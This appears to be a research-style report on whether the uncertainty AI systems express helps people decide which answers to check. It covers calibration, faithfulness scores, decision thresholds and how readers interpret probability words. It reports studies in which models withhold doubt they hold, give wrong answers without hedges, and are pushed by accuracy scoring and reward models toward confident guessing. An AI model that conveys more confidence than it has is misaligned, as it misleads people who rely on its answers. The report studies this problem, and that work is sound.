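# Whether people can act on the uncertainty that AI systems express

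## What a user needs from a statement of uncertainty

AI systems built on large language models answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is wrong. A system communicates uncertainty by marking the doubtful parts so that a reader can treat them differently from the rest. Developers have made this an aim. OpenAI (2025), in the April version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. Anthropic goes further in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models and says they should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, leave out caveats that serve no purpose, and not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

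A model can express doubt, though, and leave the reader no better able to act. The following example is constructed, and the drug in it, quastrolin, does not exist. A carer asks for the maximum daily dose for an adult with reduced kidney function. The system's best answer is 40 mg, with a 30% chance that this figure is wrong. That doubt is the same in both versions below. The vague answer reads:

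> People generally take quastrolin with food, and it may cause drowsiness. Adults can usually take up to 80 mg a day, though people with reduced kidney function may need less, typically around 40 mg. Individual needs may vary. This information is not medical advice; please consult a healthcare professional.

The specific answer reads:

> Quastrolin should be taken with food, and it makes some people drowsy. The adult maximum is 80 mg a day. For reduced kidney function, the figure I have is 40 mg. It has roughly a 3 in 10 chance of being wrong, because the limit differs between moderate and severe impairment and my sources disagree on the cutoff between them. I recommend checking the kidney-dosing table in the current package leaflet, or asking a pharmacist, before giving it.

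The vague answer contains seven hedges, counting generously. Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "may" and "typically". They apply to the food advice, which the system has no reason to doubt, as well as to the 40 mg figure. This is blanket hedging, which treats sure and doubtful claims the same way, so the reader cannot use the hedges to tell them apart. The answer's last sentence is a disclaimer, a general warning that refers to no particular claim.

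Most readers already know what a disclaimer tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Using virtual highlighters on sample notices, respondents marked "Verify the results" as helpful about four times as often as unhelpful, compared with 1.5 times for "AI can make mistakes". These ratings reflect taste and don't measure behaviour. In open comments, some respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which categories are more reliable, and how exactly they should double-check, which is information the specific answer supplies for one figure.

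### From the model's doubt to the reader's action

A warning about a doubtful claim changes a reader's decision only if four steps succeed. The model has to be less confident in that claim, the wording has to convey the difference, the reader has to revise their estimate of the chance of error, and the reader then has to act on the new estimate.

Model confidence is the probability of being right estimated from the model itself, for example from the probabilities it assigns to its own words or from how often repeated answers agree. If seven of ten runs gave 40 mg, that would suggest a confidence of about 70%. If all ten runs give 40 mg but the leaflet lists 20 mg, the warning fails at this step, and rewording it cannot fix the problem.

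Researchers judge confidence by calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, so about 70% of the figures to which it gives a 70% chance should be right. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A system that is right on 70% of dosing questions and attaches "70% sure" to every answer has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, and a carer using it can't tell which doses to look up. A system that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, yet a reader who takes the numbers at face value may well check neither. Discrimination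 matters more for deciding which answers to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of error does. It therefore recommends that buyers ask vendors whether a system can flag its own errors, since pilots usually report only accuracy.

The second step concerns faithfulness, the agreement between model confidence and expressed confidence, which is the certainty that the wording conveys. "Roughly a 3 in 10 chance that it is wrong" is faithful to a model confidence of 70%, while "Typically around 40 mg" could express almost any level of confidence. Models often leave their doubt out entirely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but did not reveal the doubt when asked only to answer. Wording can also be assessed for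 discrimination, or how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) coded the hedges that five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) used unprompted, and obtained an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

Even when a statement of uncertainty is well worded, the reader may attach the doubt to the wrong claim, or to all of them. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read long generated texts, highlight whatever seemed uncertain and explain their thinking as they went. Participants hesitated over how much text to mark. Where they lacked background knowledge, they tended to doubt the whole passage rather than any point in it. A carer who has never heard of quastrolin is in roughly the same position. Readers with no usable warning fall back on what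 looks odd. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question on checking said they check when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they know, but a wrong dose that looks plausible would not prompt that check.

The last step is reliance, which means acting on an AI answer. Reliance is appropriate when people use correct answers and don't use wrong ones. Besides using or discarding an answer, people can verify it by first checking the claim against another source, or escalate the question to a person or system better placed to settle it. A warning fails at this step if the reader believes it and acts on the answer anyway. Some of the survey's respondents skipped checking because the task was unimportant, and others because they used AI to be quick and a check was "an extra step".

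Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a weather forecast's consistency (whether it matches the forecaster's own judgment), quality (how well it matches what happened), and value (how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions). For an AI system's statements of uncertainty, faithfulness corresponds to consistency, while calibration and discrimination are aspects of quality. Value can be seen only in what the reader does, and a forecast can have high consistency and quality but no value.

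### What the doubt is about

A probability alone does not show the source of the uncertainty, which users need to know because the remedy depends on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), citing earlier work, gives this omission as the reason users find numerical estimates difficult to act on.

When a fact is in doubt, such as the 40 mg limit, the most useful thing to give the reader is the name of a reference to check it against. Readers seem to understand this when the doubtful item is concrete. Mei and colleagues observed that participants mostly used web search to check names, dates and numbers, but were more likely to ask the model to explain vague wording or unfamiliar terms.

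When a system is unsure what the user meant, it should ask. "Reduced kidney function" covers both moderate and severe impairment, and a leaflet can't show which one the carer means. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, accepts a request for clarification when a question leaves out something essential. For an ambiguous question, it also accepts an answer that acknowledges the ambiguity and covers each reading. Models frequently do neither. Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and removed the subject of each, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of these prompts and answered nearly all the rest, and their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 27 of 471 attempts stated which referent the model had assumed or noted that one was missing.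 One added sentence would have let the user correct the assumption at once, which nobody else could do.

A misunderstood question and a gap in knowledge can look alike to a user, because both make a model's repeated answers disagree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested a way to tell them apart by rewriting the question more clearly, sampling the answers again, and measuring how much the disagreement shrank. In experiments with o1-mini and with a Llama 3 model, both from 2024, it shrank most for questions that the method had labelled ambiguous and least for those it had labelled knowledge gaps.

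Other doubts concern questions that nobody has settled. If two good trials of quastrolin in kidney patients had reached opposite results, the carer could not resolve the doubt by searching, and advice to check the leaflet would waste time. An account of both findings, and of what would be sensible whichever is right, helps the reader take the safer course or wait.

Finally, the system may be poor at the task, such as doing a long calculation or reading a blurred prescription. Rephrasing the request will not help much, so the user should turn to a different tool or a person. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) distinguished missing documents, lack of ability and ill-defined questions, each with its own remedy. It found that models tended to call the question ambiguous and seldom reported a lack of ability. A user who is wrongly told that the question is ambiguous will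 rewrite it and get the same failure again.

### When checking pays

Checking a claim is not always worthwhile, even after a well-aimed warning. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, and *c* the burden of checking it, in the same units. A reader who uses the claim unchecked loses *p* × *L* on average. A reader who checks loses only *c*, if the check always finds the error. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*.

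The rule comes from the economics of weather warnings. Roulston and Smith apply it to Aesop's shepherd in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers respond to an alarm and each loses an hour's work worth $10, the response costs $60. Losing three sheep worth $200 each would cost $600, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false.

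Suppose that looking up a date in a meeting handout takes 6 minutes and a wrong date would lead to 60 minutes of corrections, so *c*/*L* is again 0.1. A reader who knows that the system gets one date in twenty wrong starts with *p* = 0.05. The expected loss is 3 minutes, which is less than the time needed to check, so the reader should not look the date up. If a warning raises *p* to 0.30, the expected loss rises to 18 minutes and the reader should look it up. If the warning raises *p* only to 0.08, the expected loss is 4.8 minutes and the reader should still not check.

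Let *p₁* be the reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong when it carries a warning, and *p₀* the estimate when it does not. The warning is useful for a decision only if *c*/*L* falls between *p₁* and *p₀*, because otherwise the reader should act the same way with or without it. When the warning is useful, its value can be computed from counts of hedged and unhedged errors. Hedging every claim does not help the reader. If a share *h* of claims carries a warning and the reader's estimates are right on average, then *h* × *p₁* + (1 − *h*) × *p₀* must equal the system's overall error rate. When every claim is hedged, *h* = 1 and *p₁* equals that overall rate, which the reader already knew.

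The drug dose is different. Suppose checking the leaflet takes 5 minutes and a wrong dose leads to ten hours of monitoring and treatment. Then *c*/*L* is 5/600, under 1%, and a carer who expects one wrong dose in twenty should check even without a warning. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when a person should confirm the steps of an AI agent, suggests mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. The specific answer helps here mainly by lowering *c*, because it names the table to open and the distinction to look for. The disclaimer in the vague answer implies a larger *c*, the time needed for a medical appointment.

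Real checks also miss errors, and they vary in length. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a check in which finding an error, if there is one, takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. Each extra minute of checking then saves time on average as long as the remaining chance of error exceeds 5/(600 − 10), about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 9 minutes at *p* = 0.05 to 18 at *p* = 0.30. This makes the rule about crossing *c*/*L* less strict, because a warning can still lead someone who would have checked anyway to check for longer.

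In the same model, underestimating *p* can lose a reader more time than overestimating it. Once the error rate is above about 8.5%, a reader who believes it is ten times lower loses 33.5 minutes per task on average, while one who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7. Lijo tested the direction of the effect on AI reviewers, not people. If the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer left seven more of the nine figures unchecked and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate in the prompt, it let none through.

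No system can apply the rule for everyone, because *c* and *L* depend on the reader. A nurse with the leaflet open and a relative at home at midnight have different thresholds for the same 40 mg dose. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related point that people act differently on the same hedged response because their tolerance for risk differs.

Roulston and Smith extend their model to a public that heeds warnings less when the threshold for issuing them is lower, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms. In the simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. When protection costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold then rises from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's severe weather service used for its early warnings. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the true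 relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood, so the 58% figure is only an illustration. Under this version of the model, a system that flagged every claim with more than a 1% chance of error would match the carer's threshold almost exactly, but only one reader in a hundred would heed it.

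## Whether a model's hedges track its chance of being wrong

A hedge about the 40 mg dose helps the carer only if the system tends to hedge the claims it gets wrong. It may fail to do so because its confidence is only weakly related to its errors, or because its wording doesn't reflect how confident it is. Telling these two problems apart requires one measure of the model's confidence and another of how confident its wording sounds.

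### Putting numbers on confidence and wording

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to the word "true". Both methods take little computation, but many commercial services hide the probabilities. The hosting service that Sadi and colleagues used left the probability field empty on every call.

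A researcher can measure agreement between repeated answers from the text alone. The researcher asks the model the same question again, often 20 times, and a second model counts how many of the new answers contradict the original. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only one call, though ordinary users rarely do this.

None of these methods is best for every model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. For the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78, agreement with 0.75, and stated percentages with only 0.53. For GPT-5 mini, stated percentages reached 0.81 and agreement 0.73.

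The standard way of comparing confidence with wording comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024). It treats an answer as a series of *n* claims. The confidence *C* in a claim is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict it. Its decisiveness *D* is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the answer's wording. The faithfulness of the answer is one minus the average gap between the two:

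*F* = 1 − (|*D₁* − *C₁*| + … + |*Dₙ* − *Cₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose an answer gives 80 mg as the adult maximum and 40 mg as the limit for reduced kidney function. Of 20 repeated answers, none contradicts the 80 mg and six contradict the 40 mg, so the confidences are 1 and 0.7. If the answer states both figures without hedging and the reader takes both as certain, the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and *F* is 0.85. If it puts "probably" before both and the reader takes that to mean 70%, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and *F* is again 0.85, because the formula penalises an unnecessary hedge as much as a missing one. An answer that hedges only the 40 mg scores 1.

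Averaging *F* over many answers would favor confident models, because a model that never hedges scores exactly its mean confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and weight the bands equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they use as the baseline. But a model that uninformatively made every answer sound 50% sure would score 0.75, because it would be off by 0.25 on average across the bands. So a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, unless the certainty it expresses also rises and falls with that confidence.

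Decisiveness is the harder of the two to measure because the score should reflect how decisive an answer sounds to a person, but researchers usually have a language model assign it. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2024 paper's scoring method on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of the same phrases. Using its own prompt and a newer model as judge raised the correlation to 0.67. Tao and colleagues instead trained a small model on human ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 17 for the 2024 method run on GPT-5.

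With those cautions, the results are consistent. The 2024 tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three early Gemini models. The models never hedged when asked questions in the ordinary way, even where their repeated answers disagreed, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, GPT-4 reached 0.63 at best and Gemini Ultra 0.70, but the link between hedging and confidence remained weak. Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with 16 later models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 when the researchers picked the best-scoring prompt for each dataset, which no user could do in advance.

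### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most people don't tell a system to hedge, so its default wording is what matters to them. In May 2026, Sadi and colleagues recorded this wording for Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one in full and one with the subject removed. Of these questions, 78 were general and 64 came from specialist or deliberately tricky sets. Two raters marked each answer as right, wrong or declined, and sorted its wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") and a middle level that included plain statements.

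The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. The hedges were still somewhat informative, since they appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. This difference corresponds to the AUROC of 0.56.

At those rates, a thousand answers would include about 170 hedged ones, 110 of them wrong, and 830 unhedged ones, 330 of them wrong. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would find a quarter of the errors. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds *c*/*L*, so the hedge changes the right decision only for readers for whom the effort of checking is between 40% and 64% of the loss it might prevent. Anyone who can check more easily, such as a carer with the leaflet to hand, should look up every answer,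 hedged or not. These were hard questions, and both error rates would be lower on easier ones, but the hedges would be no more useful unless they also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

The clearest test removes the subject of a question, so that the model has to guess what the question is about. With the subject removed, the share of wrong answers that raters found hedged rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. Any extra hedging therefore fell on right guesses at least as much as on wrong ones.

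Several features of the study may have made the models look worse than they would in practice. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging because hedges add words. Three of the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the two Gemma models had reasoning switched off. These settings probably matter, because Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's wording tracked its errors much better when it used about 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question than when it used none. The study also included no proprietary systems.

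The labels also have weaknesses. When the raters first coded the wording, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They re-read the definitions and scored that column again, as their protocol allowed, and then agreed completely. But raters can agree on a wrong label. Elsewhere in the study, both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team had to relabel 247 replies. The middle level of wording also included "likely" and "generally", which most people would call hedges, so fewer than 75.3% of the wrong answers were truly unqualified. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw.

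Because Sadi and colleagues compared wording with correctness and had no measure of confidence, their results can't show whether the models lacked doubt or left it out. The SimpleQA experiments by Tao and colleagues help here, because they scored the same models' default wording, their wording when told to hedge if uncertain, and two direct estimates of confidence. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge | Stated percentage | Agreement between answers |
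|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

These scores count a refusal such as "I don't know" as zero confidence, so a model can score well by declining hard questions, even if it never hedges an answer. That may explain GPT-5 mini's score of 0.76, which fell to 0.54 on another question set. The ten models tested on SimpleQA averaged 0.56 with the default wording and 0.68 when instructed to hedge.

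Claude Sonnet 4 could evidently hedge on the answers it was more likely to get wrong, but it mostly didn't until someone asked. GPT-5 gave informative percentages, but its hedges predicted errors at close to chance level even when it was told to use them. In both cases, a user reading a default answer lacks information about how likely it is to be wrong, which the developer could have obtained from the same model.

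### Whether a model's "probably" has a meaning of its own

All the comparisons so far are based on how a person would read the hedges. A model might use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, which would mislead a newcomer but could help a regular user who had learned this pattern. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 datasets.

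The researchers told each model to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. They measured the model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed, then averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing each phrase. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its value would be 0.8. Sentences with no uncertainty phrase were averaged as a separate group. If a model used these phrases consistently in its own way, each phrase would keep the same value on new questions, and different phrases would have clearly different values.

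The values held up fairly well within one dataset, where those from the training questions differed from the model's confidence on test questions by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A user who had learned how much confidence a model's "probably" indicated on history questions could easily be off by 20 percentage points on medical ones.

The phrases also had similar values. Within a dataset, their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 0.08 and 0.29, and it was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's phrases averaged 80% confidence, a coefficient of 0.08 would put most of them within about six points of that, regardless of what they mean in English. The values were similar even though the underlying confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1 on each task. This similarity may also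 make the two Gemini models' low prediction errors less impressive, because values that hardly differ are easy to predict.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out statements without hedges. The average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, readers can learn something about confidence from whether a statement is hedged, but little from whether the hedge is "possibly" or "probably". The prompt asked for hedges, so the models' default wording may be even less consistent.

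### Why training favours confident wording

Sadi and colleagues connect their findings to an argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is always the best policy. If tests instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess would raise the average score only when it was more likely right than wrong.

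Accuracy scoring doesn't reward hedging a guess either. A grader who looks only at the dose gives "40 mg" and "possibly 40 mg, but I'm unsure" the same mark. Sadi and colleagues observed unflagged guessing, which is what one would expect from models selected this way. Their study doesn't test this explanation, though, because it didn't vary the models' training or evaluation.

Human preferences may push in the same direction, and the evidence for this is more direct, though it comes from older models. Developers commonly have people choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined several stages of this process, using models available in 2023.

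GPT, Claude and LLaMA-2 models attached a marker of certainty or uncertainty to only 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. With prompts that drew out more markers, the models used phrases of certainty in 20% of answers and phrases of doubt in 14%, and 47% of the answers marked as certain were wrong. Versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 without preference training favoured phrases of doubt over phrases of certainty.

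The team then used an open-source reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying the opening phrase of the replies. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with phrases such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86. A language model trained to maximize such scores would learn to drop both hedges and claims of certainty. That would leave plain statements, which Zhou and colleagues found that users trust almost as readily as those claims.

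The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much weaker bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. Some of that bias may be reasonable, since the hedged answers may also have been worse, and counting phrases can't separate the two effects. The experiments do show that a reward model can penalize hedging heavily even when its training data disfavors it only slightly.

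Later results suggest that post-training can help or hurt. Liu and colleagues found that Tulu 3, a family of open models trained on top of Llama 3.1, was often more reluctant to express uncertainty than Llama 3.1 itself. Yet with the best prompt for each dataset, the faithfulness of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model rose slightly over three stages of training, from 0.52 to 0.55, and instruction-tuned models generally did better than their untuned counterparts. The ability to follow instructions to hedge seems to help, even if the same training makes models less likely to hedge by default.

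### Correcting the wording

The simplest remedy is to give the model better instructions. Liu and colleagues first tried 12 prompting strategies, such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promised rewards for honest hedging. The best of them raised a model's average faithfulness by up to 0.08, and none worked across all models and datasets. Two established techniques for aligning confidence with accuracy, when combined with a request to hedge, cut faithfulness scores from above 0.5 to below 0.3.

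Their own method, MetaFaith, borrows the idea of metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, from psychology. The researchers write a master prompt that describes metacognitive strategies, and a language model uses it to generate calibration prompts. These instruct the answering model to reflect on its confidence and include that confidence in its answer. The researchers then use one calibration prompt as the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every question, and can use the same one for every dataset. One such prompt tells the model that it has good metacognitive sensitivity and privileged access to its internal signals of uncertainty. The method requires no training or access to the model's parameters.

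Over 14 models and ten datasets, the team reports gains in faithfulness of up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a prompt that simply asked for uncertainty. Neither figure shows that readers could tell which answers to check. Liu and Cohan later applied a MetaFaith prompt to four models and found that their hedges became harder to tell apart by confidence. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. As the 50%-sure example showed, a model can raise its faithfulness score just by sounding moderately unsure more often, which would produce narrower hedging together with a higher score. The published figures don't show how much of the gain comes from this.

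Changing the default, so that nobody has to write a prompt, requires training. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It builds training examples from the model's own answers in five steps:

1. The model answers a question, and the researchers keep ten sampled answers.
2. A program splits each answer into claims. The experiments skipped this step because almost every answer made just one.
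3. A second model checks each claim against the other nine answers, and the share that don't contradict it becomes the confidence.
4. A table converts the confidence into a phrase. Above 0.9 the phrase is "certain", from 0.55 to 0.70 "likely", from 0.2 to 0.3 "unlikely", and at 0.1 or below "impossible".
5. Another model works the phrase into the sentence, or a template adds it at the end.

The researchers then train the model to reproduce the hedged answers. Suppose seven of ten answers about quastrolin give a limit of 40 mg and three give 20 mg. Each 40 mg answer matches six of the other nine, so it becomes "It is likely that the limit is 40 mg" in the training text. Each 20 mg answer matches only two of the other nine, so it becomes "It is unlikely that the limit is 20 mg". Both go into the training set in the original proportions. The method needs no answer key, and it is meant to change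 how the model words its answers without changing the answers themselves.

Training OLMo 2 13B to work hedges into its sentences raised its faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works. Asking the untrained model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other question sets, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The trained model used phrases from the whole table, so blanket hedging does not explain the gain. If the model had assigned those phrases at random in the same proportions, it would have scored about 0.63.

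The trained model's answers can still mislead. It called its answer "impossible" in 34% of PopQA cases and "almost impossible" in another 20%. If ten attempts at a question produce ten different names, each has a measured confidence of zero, and the method teaches the model to write that each is impossible. Calling a name impossible sounds like evidence against it, when the model is only guessing. In one published example, the model was asked who directed *Two of Us* and replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. "I don't know" would have been more useful. The accuracy figures also count an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, even in a sentence calling that name impossible.

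Faithfulness scores also do not measure errors that the model makes consistently. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong, and they did not test whether its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues tested this with a similar method. They sorted 200 SimpleQA questions into five levels by how closely Qwen3-8B's repeated answers agreed, had larger models write sentences at the matching level of confidence, and trained Qwen3-8B on the 8,000 resulting pairs.

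On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training raised the AUROC of the model's default wording from 0.50 to 0.73, slightly above the score for agreement among ten repeated answers. On the harder SimpleQA questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, below the 0.66 achieved by telling the model to hedge, without training. The average gap on SimpleQA between how sure the model sounded and how often it was right fell only from 78 to 75 percentage points with training.

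## What readers infer from words of probability and from plain statements

If the system's answer is "probably 40 mg", the carer has to estimate from the word "probably" how often such answers are wrong. If the answer is just "40 mg", the carer still makes an estimate, using whatever other information is available. People had trouble interpreting words like "probably" long before AI systems used them.

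### How far people differ over "likely"

Kent, who led the CIA office that wrote forecasts for policymakers, opens *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) with an officer's briefing on aerial photographs. The officer reports that there is a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" the country will extend it. The photographs establish that the airfield exists, but listeners have to guess what odds the officer means by "almost certainly" and "possible".

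Kent learned how differently people interpret such phrases after a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him gave odds between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20. He proposed giving the common terms fixed meanings, so that "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12. According to the CIA's later introduction to the essay, his efforts to quantify these judgments "did not prevail". Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the others.

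From the 1980s, the psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu systematically studied words of probability. Groups of people rank the phrases consistently, but individuals attach quite different numbers to them. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, measured this spread again with 14 phrases from Wallsten's work. They asked 94 people in the US to read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and rate how probable the speaker thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

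The most common number for a phrase made up only 28% of the answers on average, and two participants' answers matched about 18% of the time. Near misses count as disagreements in both figures. A typical participant's average for a phrase was about 9 percentage points from the group's. If the group reads "probably" as 70%, one reader may see a 21% chance that the 40 mg figure is wrong and another a 39% chance. If both check only when the chance of error is above 30%, the second reader would check the figure and the first would not.

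The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, defines its words of probability numerically, much as Kent wanted. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested these terms on people in 24 countries. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart. The pattern held across 17 languages.

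Readers tend to interpret words of probability as closer to 50% than their definitions, which loses the writer's precision and wastes the reader's effort. Someone who reads "very likely" as 75% will check more such claims than they need to, because they expect a quarter of them to be wrong when the definition allows at most a tenth.

### Whether models use the words as people do

Belem and colleagues put the same sentences to ten language models from 2023 and 2024. Seven of them, including GPT-4, Gemini and the larger Llama 3, gave numbers that fitted the group's answers better than a typical participant's did. Gemini's number matched a randomly chosen participant's 25% of the time, while two participants' numbers matched each other 18% of the time. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not give higher numbers to more confident phrases.

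The models' answers also varied less than people's. This matters for the faithfulness scores in the previous section, which usually rely on a language model to rate how decisive an answer sounds. A good model's rating can be close to the average reader's, but it doesn't show how much readers disagree.

The models were worse than people at judging a speaker's certainty separately from whether the claim was true. In a further test, the speakers made true and false claims about well-known facts. The ratings should have depended only on the phrase used, but the six models that best matched people rated the speaker's certainty 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. The difference was much smaller for people. A model that rates decisiveness may therefore rate the same hedge as less decisive when it recognizes that the answer is wrong.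 Hedges would then seem to separate right from wrong answers better than they do for a reader who doesn't know the facts.

The bias also affects what models write. The team gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists found a claim "probable". ChatGPT's headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests possible link" when the claim was that early vaccination is a cause of autism. The second headline may well be the more responsible one, but readers could not tell from either that the scientists had called the claim "probable".

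*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) later tested the opposite task, finding a word for a known number. It gave nine models the role of explaining another system's predictions. Most were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but one was the recent commercial model GPT-5.4. For each case the researchers drew 100 probabilities around a chosen value. With the value set at 75%, most of the draws fell between about 61% and 85% in the most scattered cases and between 72% and 78% in the tightest. The model then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

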